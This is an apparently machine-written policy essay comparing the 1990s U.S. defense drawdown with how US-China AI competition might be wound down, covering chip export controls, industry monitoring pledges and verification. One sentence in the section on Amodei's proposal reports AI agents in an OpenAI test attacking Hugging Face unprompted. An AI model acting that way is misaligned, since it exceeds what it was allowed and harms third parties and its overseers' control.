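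Several of the worst problems also had narrow causes. The Project on Defense Alternatives' *The Readiness Crisis of the U.S. Air Force* attributes much of the decline in aircraft readiness to the Air Force underestimating its need for spare parts. It funded only 90 percent of the parts it needed in 1996 and 82 percent in 1997. It had raised the share to 95 percent in 1998 and 100 percent in 1999, before Clinton proposed his increase. Parts take one to three years to reach aircraft after they are budgeted, which may be why Shelton was still reporting a decline in January 1999.

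The Air Force and Navy were also about 2,000 pilots short. Korb (2002), in *Are U.S. Forces Unprepared and Underfunded?*, attributes 80 percent of the shortage to the services' decision to train too few pilots in the early 1990s, and the rest to hiring by airlines. General Michael Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, called the cut in training "a terrible mistake".

Korb and the Project on Defense Alternatives both favored lower defense budgets, but on these two points they relied on the Air Force's own admissions. Their evidence doesn't rule out the drawdown as a cause, because training fewer pilots was one of the ways the services shrank. In *Right Sizing the Force*, Rostker similarly criticizes the drawdown as a whole, arguing that cutting recruitment leaves a force with too few experienced people years later.

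The broader claim that the Pentagon had underfunded its operating accounts is weaker, since operating money per service member rose during the drawdown. Some of that money went to buildings the services no longer needed. The Air Force's floor space per person grew by more than 15 percent between 1989 and 1996 because it cut personnel faster than it closed bases.

In 2012, the Congressional Research Service concluded that the readiness problems people had feared in the early 1990s had not occurred. The services kept up their operating budgets by spending less on new weapons.

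### The $112 billion plan

Congress moved first. It added nearly $9 billion to the 1999 defense budget within weeks of the hearing, although by Brookings' count only about $1 billion was for existing readiness problems. Clinton's plan for fiscal 2000–2005 followed early in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY2000* divides it, in rounded figures, as follows:

- $35 billion for military pay and benefits
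- $49 billion for operation and maintenance
- $29 billion for weapons and facilities

The chiefs had asked for $148 billion. They got everything they wanted for people and readiness, but only about half for weapons and facilities.

The plan added less new money than its total suggested. Only $84 billion came from raising the Pentagon's budget. Another $26 billion was money the Pentagon expected to save because inflation was lower than planned, and the rest came from canceling earlier appropriations. After inflation, the national defense budget for 2005 would be 3.6 percent above that of 1999. A House member complained in the Congressional Record that half to two thirds of the increase would come after Clinton left office. The share was larger when measured by budget year, with about three quarters of the increase falling after fiscal 2001, the last year for which Clinton proposed a budget.

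Still, the long decline was over, and the plan would raise procurement from $49 billion in 1999 to $75 billion in 2005. *Chiefs Tell Senate DoD Needs Money for Modernization* (Garamone 2000) reported that the chiefs told the Senate in September 2000 that current readiness was fine but modernization needed more money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Chiefs Speak Out* put the total shortfall at $48 billion to $58 billion a year. Two years earlier the chiefs had asked for an average of about $25 billion a year in extra funding, and Clinton had agreed to three quarters of it. Their estimate doubled partly because they now counted more of the cost of replacing old weapons. The shortfall is the gap between the budget and a list of requirements, so it can grow while the budget is rising.

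### Spending after 2001

The attacks of September 2001 turned a modest increase into a very large one. The defense budget for fiscal 2002 was about $344 billion, $33 billion more than the year before, and Congress added another $20 billion for the war on terrorism.

*Defense Drawdowns* (Ulrich, 2012), a paper by an Army colonel at the Army War College, compares the later peak with earlier ones. Its amounts are in 2012 prices and include the cost of wars.

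| | Defense spending, billions |
|---|---|
| Cold War peak, fiscal 1987 | $561 |
| Usual low point after Korea, Vietnam and the Cold War | about $375 |
| Peak during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, fiscal 2009 | $717 |
| Fiscal 2012 | $646 |

Defense spending in 2009 was 28 percent above the Cold War peak and nearly twice the usual low point. The wars account for only part of the increase. Without them, the Pentagon's 2012 budget would have been $531 billion, just 5 percent below the 1987 peak, even though the force was much smaller.

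Spending then fell as American troops left Iraq and Congress tried to reduce the deficit. The Budget Control Act of 2011 led the Pentagon to plan on spending $450 billion to $500 billion less over ten years than it had expected. Ulrich calculated that if this drawdown followed the earlier pattern, the budget excluding war costs would fall by about 24 percent. Spending stopped falling in the middle of the decade, when it was still well above $375 billion, and rose again from 2018.

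### Did the 1990s cause today's shortages?

Before 2022, American factories made about 14,000 of the Army's standard 155-millimeter artillery shells a month, far fewer than Ukraine later fired. The Navy has roughly 50 attack submarines and wants 66. Some analysts blame shortages like these on the cuts of the 1990s. The Heritage Foundation, for example, argued in 2012 that a procurement holiday dating from the early 1990s had left the military with aging ships, planes and vehicles.

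The argument that the cuts went too far starts with skipped purchases. Procurement budgets stayed just under $45 billion a year from fiscal 1994 to 1998. The chairman of the House Military Procurement Subcommittee later recalled that in 1995 General John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had called for $60 billion a year by 1998. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottoming Out* (1995) reported that the Air Force had bought no combat aircraft since 1994 and would buy none until 1998.

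The effects took years to appear. Korb gives the average age in years of the main types of equipment, with projections for 2015:

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2015 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force fighters | 11 | 13 | 18 |
| Navy and Marine fighters | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Bombers | 21 | 23 | 38 |
| Attack submarines | 14 | 13 | 17 |
| Surface warships | 16 | 13 | 20 |
| Amphibious ships | 19 | 20 | 19 |

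Submarines and surface warships were younger on average in 2000 than in 1990, although the Navy had bought few submarines. A shrinking fleet can retire its oldest ships first, which lowers the average age without any new purchases. Once the fleet stops shrinking, it ages quickly unless the Navy buys more ships. With no bomber purchases planned, the bombers' average age was set to rise by 15 years in 15 years.

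Older equipment also costs more to repair, which left less money for replacing it. Suppliers without orders closed or moved into other work, and more than half of the country's ammunition sites were gone by 2001. When the Pentagon wanted more Stinger antiaircraft missiles in 2022, it had not bought any for itself in about 18 years, and some of the parts were no longer available.

The main objection is that the United States had two decades of high spending to repair the damage. Buying $45 billion of equipment a year instead of $60 billion left a gap of $75 billion over fiscal 1994–98, or roughly $100 billion in 2012 prices. Ulrich reports that the Pentagon was spending about 22 percent of its budget on equipment in 2012, which is about $117 billion even without war costs, so one year's purchases would have covered the gap. Brookings mentions estimates that the Pentagon needed $70 billion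 a year or more. Against $70 billion, the gap would be about $170 billion in 2012 prices, still less than a year and a half of purchases.

This comparison is a little unfair to the Pentagon, which also had to replace equipment it was wearing out in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Specter of a "Hollow Force" Called Into Question* (2012) supports the same conclusion, quoting a Congressional Research Service finding that by 2012 the services had invested about as heavily in modern equipment as they had during the Reagan buildup.

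Much of that equipment suited other wars. The Pentagon bought thousands of armored trucks that could survive roadside bombs, but they do little to relieve a shortage of shells or submarines. It also chose expensive designs. Korb complained in 2002 that an F-22 fighter cost $210 million, seven times as much as the latest F-16, and that the Pentagon had spent the previous decade in an arms race with itself.

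The case for blaming the 1990s is strongest for submarines, because an attack submarine serves for about 33 years. At that rate, a fleet of 50 needs about one and a half new ones a year. From fiscal 1992 through 1997, the Navy needed nine and Congress funded one. Most of the missing eight would still be in service today. But from 1998 through 2010, the Navy needed about 20 and Congress funded 12, leaving it another eight short, mostly from years when defense spending was rising fast. By this rough count, the drawdown explains about half of the missing submarines.

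The case is weaker for ammunition. The drawdown closed the plants, but the government could have paid for spare capacity at any time after 2001 and did not, because its wars against insurgents used few artillery shells. The Army had also let its ammunition plants decay after earlier wars, so even if the plants had stayed open through the 1990s, they might not have lasted until 2022. For surface warships, later decisions probably mattered more than the drawdown. The Navy was still buying destroyers steadily in the 1990s, but it later built only three of the 32 ships it had planned for the new Zumwalt class.

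### Rearmament since 2022

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, its eleventh annual rise in a row, according to SIPRI (2026). Growth after inflation was only 2.9 percent because American spending fell by 7.5 percent, to $954 billion. SIPRI attributes the slowdown largely to a cut in American military aid to other countries. Spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2 percent. China spent an estimated $336 billion and Russia $190 billion, or 7.5 percent of Russia's GDP.

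European military spending rose by 14 percent, to $864 billion. Military Times' *Global military spending surges and reaches record high* (2026) reports that spending by NATO's European members grew faster than in any year since 1953. Germany's spending rose by 24 percent, to $114 billion, and passed 2 percent of GDP for the first time since 1990. Spain's rose by half. Twenty-two of NATO's 29 European members now spend at least 2 percent of GDP, according to European Pravda's *SIPRI* (2026).

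At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, the NATO allies pledged to raise spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for their armed forces and up to 1.5 percent for related needs such as roads, ports and cyber defense. Germany plans to reach 3.5 percent by 2029. Based on the size of its economy in 2025, that would be about $173 billion a year, roughly 50 percent more than it spent that year.

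The apparent size of Europe's peace dividend also depends on these targets. In an economy of that size, a year of spending at 1.5 percent of GDP saves about $25 billion if the baseline is 2 percent, and about $99 billion if it is 3.5 percent. Neither baseline measures what Germany would have spent if the Cold War had continued, because NATO's leaders adopted the 2 percent target in 2014 and the 3.5 percent target is a response to a war that began later.

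The fall in American spending may be brief. In December 2025 Congress authorized about $901 billion for national defense in fiscal 2026, and a separate law that July had provided about $150 billion more over several years. President Trump has called for $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027.

### What came back quickly and what did not

The fastest American buildup of the Cold War came after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By Ulrich's figures, defense spending rose from $192 billion in fiscal 1950 to $606 billion in fiscal 1952, in 2012 prices, and the active forces grew from 1.5 million to 3.6 million. The table compares that buildup with estimates from the 1990s.

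| | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Weeks to two years | The additions of 1998; the tripling of 1950–52 |
| Troops | About two years | The growth of 1950–52, with a draft |
| Spare parts | One to three years | Estimates for Air Force parts |
| Major weapons | 3 to 10 years from contract to service | Brookings |
| Experienced personnel | At least 5 to 10 years | Brookings |

Rebuilding troops and weapons would probably take longer today than it did during the Korean War. The government could then draft men, recall veterans of the Second World War, and reopen wartime factories. Even so, the first American ground unit to fight in Korea was outnumbered and poorly equipped, and retreated with heavy casualties. Today the United States has no draft, and Rostker warns that reserve ground forces would not be ready for combat as quickly as planners assume.

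Skilled people take longer to replace because experience takes years to gain. An air force that trains too few pilots one year can train more the next, but a decade later it will still be short of pilots with ten years' experience. The same is true of welders and engineers in a shipyard.

Production is harder to expand for more complex weapons. By 2025, the Army had nearly tripled its monthly output of artillery shells to about 40,000, although its goal was 100,000. Submarine production has been much harder to increase. Congress has funded two attack submarines in most years since 2011, but the two shipyards that build them have recently delivered only slightly more than one a year, partly because they and their suppliers cannot find enough skilled workers.

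## What does the drawdown suggest about winding down competition in AI?

Writers on artificial intelligence often compare the US-China rivalry to the Cold War, but they usually mean the arms race, not the drawdown that followed. The Free Press introduced one such essay by warning that the dangers of the AI race, like those of the nuclear arms race, will not go away on their own. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) offers the closest comparison with the 1990s. It compares today's controls on chip exports with COCOM, the Western committee that restricted sales to communist countries until 1994.

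Nobody appears to have published a comparison between AI and the drawdown itself. Any lessons are therefore inferences from what happened to budgets, bases and agencies in the 1990s, and their reliability depends on how similar the two cases are.

### Measures and talks in late 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Companies need thousands of these chips, many of them designed by the American firm Nvidia, to build and run the most capable AI systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, the Biden administration also planned to cap how many chips various other countries could buy, but the Trump administration dropped that plan. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Policy tightened again on November 17, 2026,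 when the Commerce Department said it would restrict chip shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies had been getting computing power, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Congress may go further in the annual defense bill. After months of negotiations, House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three measures:

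- The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are and report suspected smuggling.
- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules.
- The Match Act would press allies, such as the Netherlands and Japan, to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed gave it in early December. Congress had not yet voted on the final bill.

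The rules for AI companies at home are much looser. On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promised to monitor their AI models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It also seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation.

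China and the United States also agreed at a summit in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

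The most discussed proposal for slowing down came from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the two or three leading AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which could make progress too fast to control. The second is that in July a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the website Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI, although nobody had told them to. Amodei wants to slow development rather than halt it. He proposes that each company let independent evaluators work inside it almost like employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for a federal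 law that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, takes nearly everyone's sudden agreement as a bad sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the reactions, reports that Trump refused to slow down and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

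### What would count as an end

The Cold War ended in events that anyone could watch, above all the breakup of the Soviet Union. People still argued about which threats remained, but nobody could claim that Soviet tank armies were about to cross Germany.

Winning an AI race might not end it, because the loser would still have its engineers and power plants, and good reason to keep trying. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most human mental work, would gain lasting dominance. But such a victory would look more like 1945, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and the arms race was about to begin, than like 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed.

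Others think the AI race has no finish line. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold brings a decisive or permanent advantage. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay republished by QOSHE, calls the idea of one finish line and one victor misleading because the two countries are not following the same path. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what leading in AI means: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long.

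Observers disagree even about how far China now trails the United States. The Cipher Brief article puts China two to three months behind on the most advanced models, while the commentary on reactions to Amodei treats China as too far behind to threaten the American lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that China is trying to win, at least judging by its public words and behavior. If people cannot agree on how large the American lead is or whether both sides are racing, they are unlikely to agree that the race is over.

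However, an agreed end to the rivalry may matter less than it seems. American defense budgets began falling before the Berlin Wall opened, partly because of the federal deficit. AI spending could likewise fall for reasons largely unrelated to China, such as disappointing profits or a serious accident. But such a decline would be easy to reverse because the rivalry would remain.

### Who pays

The Pentagon was almost the only American buyer of fighters and submarines, so it could shrink the industry by ordering less. But private investors and customers pay for most AI. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four firms planned to spend 77 percent more than the year before on data centers and other long-lived assets. The $725 billion total is about four fifths of what Congress authorized for national defense in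 fiscal 2026, though some of it is unrelated to AI.

A government that wanted less AI development would therefore have to restrict or tax other people's spending, which is harder than cutting its own. In 1993 Perry could tell contractors to merge because the Pentagon was their main customer. AI companies would also have trouble agreeing among themselves to slow down, because rivals that agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei wants companies to coordinate the pace of their work, but acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

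The savings would go to different people too. Cutting defense reduced federal borrowing, so the deficit gave both parties a reason to do it. If AI companies built fewer data centers, they and their investors would keep the money, and the Treasury might collect less tax. The government has sometimes had a direct financial stake in selling more chips. In August 2025 Trump said Nvidia and AMD, another chip designer, would pay the United States 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Winding down competition in AI would therefore give Congress no obvious equivalent of the peace dividend to spend or save.

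*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, partly answers the objection that AI policy is different because private companies are involved. It compares these companies with defense contractors and notes that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of broader American capability. Their reaction is a good reason to expect China to respond to what AI companies do. But Washington lacks the control over these companies that it had over defense contractors, who had few other customers for their weapons.

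### What inspectors could count

Inspectors in the 1990s could count tanks and watch workers cut up bombers. A government could delete a trained AI model in front of inspectors, but it could not prove that no copy remained, because a model is a large file of numbers and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Competitors can also imitate a model without stealing it by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation.

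The equipment is easier to find, because training the most advanced models takes large data centers full of specialized chips. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that technology for verifying a chip's location could make smuggling negligible, and says Nvidia has reportedly built it. In November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to use its tracking technology. But a chip's location does not show who is using it. Chinese firms can rent chips in other countries, and Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* describes another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, meant to stop them.

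Arms control in the 1990s faced a similar split. Inspectors could check long-range missiles, but Bush and Gorbachev limited short-range nuclear weapons through unverified pledges. Bush could risk relying on pledges because he had little further use for those weapons, whereas AI companies most want to keep their newest models. An AI agreement would probably have to limit chips and data centers and rely on weaker assurances about the models themselves. Amodei's embedded evaluators resemble the American monitors who watched the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant, but the evaluators would also need to understand the work inside.

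Even if chips could be counted reliably, a fixed limit on them would allow more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Destroying a tank in 1993 had a more lasting effect because the tanks that remained did not improve by themselves.

### What happens to the experts

Western governments offered grants to former Soviet weapons scientists because those scientists had lost their funding. AI researchers are not poor, and if their company slowed down, both it and its rivals would still want to employ them. A grant large enough to keep a Russian physicist in Russia would therefore hardly affect where AI researchers work.

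AI researchers take their knowledge with them when they move. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that in December 2025, Chinese engineers who had worked on Google's AI chips released what they described as a domestic version. China also trains about half of the world's AI researchers, according to the Cipher Brief, so no American program could cover most of the people with this knowledge.

The nuclear weapons laboratories, which turned from designing new warheads to maintaining old ones, may be a more useful precedent. Amodei suggests something similar when he says that companies should use the extra time to make AI systems safer. Researchers would be more likely to accept a slowdown that left them with interesting work. The drawback is that scientists who study the most advanced models keep the skills and equipment needed to resume the race, just as the weapons laboratories kept the ability to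 design warheads.

Researchers could also help write the limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that they should do so for military AI. Diplomats need someone to explain what a model can do and what an inspector should look for, but many of the best-informed people work for companies the rules would restrain.

### What continues if nobody acts

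In the 1990s Congress had to vote on the defense budget every year, while most agencies continued until someone ended them. Similarly, some of the AI measures need regular renewal and others continue by default.

| | If nobody acts | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | They continue | The Commerce Department, or Congress by law |
| White House accord | It stays on paper, without legal force | Any company, by ignoring its promises |
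| US–China AI dialogue | It fades unless officials keep meeting | Either government |
| US–China trade truce | It expires in January 2027 | Either government, by not renewing it |
| Private spending on AI | It continues while investors supply the money | The companies and their investors |

Cooperation in this table, unlike competition, needs constant effort to continue. The trade truce, for example, was due to expire on November 10, and the two governments extended it by only two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Officials could make the dialogue last longer by turning it into an office with its own staff. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would probably need dedicated technical employees, and that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents.

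Meanwhile, the US government is creating an institution for the AI competition. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States in the lead. The force will report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It may be short-lived, but if it gets a budget and permanent staff, the experience of the intelligence agencies suggests that it would find other work when its original purpose faded.

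### How chip export controls could end

The 2018 export control law has no expiry date, so the controls will not lapse as the older law did in 1994. But ending them would not require a vote in Congress, because, as The Standard notes, the Commerce Department has broad authority to block or allow exports of advanced chips on its own. Trump's decision on the H200 was made without Congress, as was the Clinton administration's decision in 1994 to drop licensing requirements for many ordinary computers. If the controls wind down, it will probably be through exceptions like these, long before anyone proposes repeal.

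The AI Overwatch Act would make that harder. Hindustan Times reports that the proposed laws could let Congress block deals the administration has already cleared. A president who wanted to relax the rules would need Congress to at least tolerate the change. To end the controls against a president's wishes, Congress would have to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

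The politics of chip controls differ from those of base closures. A base had a few determined defenders, and the taxpayers who would have gained from closing it hardly noticed. With chip controls, the few with the most at stake want the restrictions loosened. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months ending in October, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove an earlier chip measure from the defense bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the measure, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

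The controls grew in 2026, when they should have weakened if concentrated interests usually won. The immediate cause was a scandal over media reports linking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy. China called the espionage allegation unfounded. But The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) notes that the Senate had already put all three measures in its version of the bill, and that they had sponsors from both parties. Anyone who tried to end the controls would face opposition from those sponsors, and probably from some American AI companies as well. Amodei supports the restrictions for national security reasons, and they also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

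Allied governments could weaken the controls even if Washington does not decide to. COCOM lost its veto over exports when its members stopped agreeing on a common enemy. The Match Act would use American pressure in place of such agreement. Lind and Mastanduno found that COCOM's controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. The current controls have also expanded, from chips to manufacturing equipment and now to shipments through Southeast Asia. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* notes that the Soviet economy was largely isolated from the West by choice, whereas China trades widely.

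There is less agreement on whether the controls work. CEPA's *Chip Export Controls Don't Work* argues that they hurt American exporters and sped up Chinese chip development. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that loosening them may make sense if a decisive breakthrough isn't near, because they would matter most if one were. Supporters reply that even leaky controls make AI development much more expensive for China. COCOM's history does not settle the question. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that it failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, while ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that it worked for all practical purposes, despite constant complaints at the time. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as working, since controls that fail to stop a rival may still slow it down.

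This dispute affects how the controls might end. If they are failing, Washington would lose little by giving them up, but it would also get little in return. Controls that work are useful in a negotiation, but Washington will be reluctant to trade them away.

### Three tools from the 1990s

An independent commission could propose a package of AI measures that Congress or the two governments had to accept or reject as a whole, but the conditions that made this method work for military bases don't hold for AI. Most members of Congress already agreed that some bases had to close, many districts might lose one, and nobody knew in advance which districts would. In AI, Trump and Amodei do not agree that the country should slow down, only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and the leading ones know they would lose the most from a limit on progress. The method would fit a narrower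 task better, such as choosing which outdated items to remove from the export control lists, where lawmakers might accept the goal but defend particular restrictions.

Congress already uses a kind of all-or-nothing package to start programs rather than close them. The defense bill has passed every year for half a century, so a member who dislikes its chip measures would have to vote against the whole bill to stop them. Bundling therefore helps whoever assembles the package, whether they want to cut programs or add them.

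Sunset clauses look more promising because AI changes so quickly. A rule based on today's most powerful chip may soon restrict an ordinary one. But officials can renew a restriction under another law, as presidents did with emergency orders after 1994, so a sunset clause would also have to forbid such substitutes. Drafters can also use time limits to keep a restriction in place for a minimum period. The SAFE Chips Act, which six senators proposed in December 2025, would have required at least 30 months of license denials for chips more powerful than those already allowed.

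A time limit might suit a slowdown better than it suits export controls. The budget caps of 1990 held for several years, and defense planners valued their predictability. Amodei thinks about one or two years of extra time would be useful, and companies might accept a limit on AI development of that length more readily than an open-ended one. But they would also have an incentive to stockpile chips and ideas and race ahead when the limit expired.

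Paid transition would do least for AI researchers. Under the 1991 formula for departing troops, someone with five years of service would receive nine months' pay. A soldier who took the money had to find a new kind of work, but an AI researcher could take it and join a competitor. The payments would need conditions, such as a commitment to work on safety, which would make them more like the grants to Russian scientists than severance pay.

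Construction workers and towns that depend on data centers would have a better claim to help. The 1990s evidence suggests basing that help on what they lost rather than on their industry, since displaced aerospace workers fared about as badly as other displaced factory workers. The same argument applies to people who lose jobs because AI keeps advancing, who may well outnumber those who would lose jobs if it slowed.

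### The case against the comparison

The drawdown followed the end of a rivalry, while Amodei's slowdown would have to happen during one. In 1991 the United States could cut its forces without worrying much that Moscow would overtake it. Today, Washington and Beijing would each have to worry that the other would overtake it if it slowed down. A critic could therefore say that the 1990s show only how countries behave after a rivalry ends. The arms control talks of the 1970s and 1980s would be a better guide, because both sides were still building weapons at the time.

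AI may also be dangerous in ways that have little to do with China. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, argues that nuclear deterrence became fairly stable because the two sides faced the same choices repeatedly, while AI keeps changing and may start a crisis that neither side intended. Nuclear warheads also did not choose targets or help design better warheads, as AI might. If AI companies lose control of their systems, friendly relations between the United States and China would not remove the threat, and one careless company could cause a disaster even without a race. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

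The public lost little that it would miss when governments cut weapons, except for the jobs. Slowing AI could delay medical treatments and other products that people want. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Even if he is far too optimistic, a delay would deprive the public of benefits in a way that retiring a tank division did not.

The comparison may even encourage the rivalry it is meant to help end. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks find that the Cold War framing owes much to officials and commentators who treat AI as a national security issue. Chinese officials can cite such language as proof that talk of safety is a cover for containing China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race. They will find it harder to act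 on that interest if each assumes the other is already racing.

These objections are strong against using the drawdown to predict relations between the United States and China, but weaker against using it to understand how the American government makes policy. Congress still votes on the defense bill every year, the Commerce Department still decides on export licenses, and presidents still have the emergency powers that kept export controls in force after 1994. An American official who wanted to relax chip controls in 2030 would face much the same procedures as in the 1990s, however much the technology had changed.
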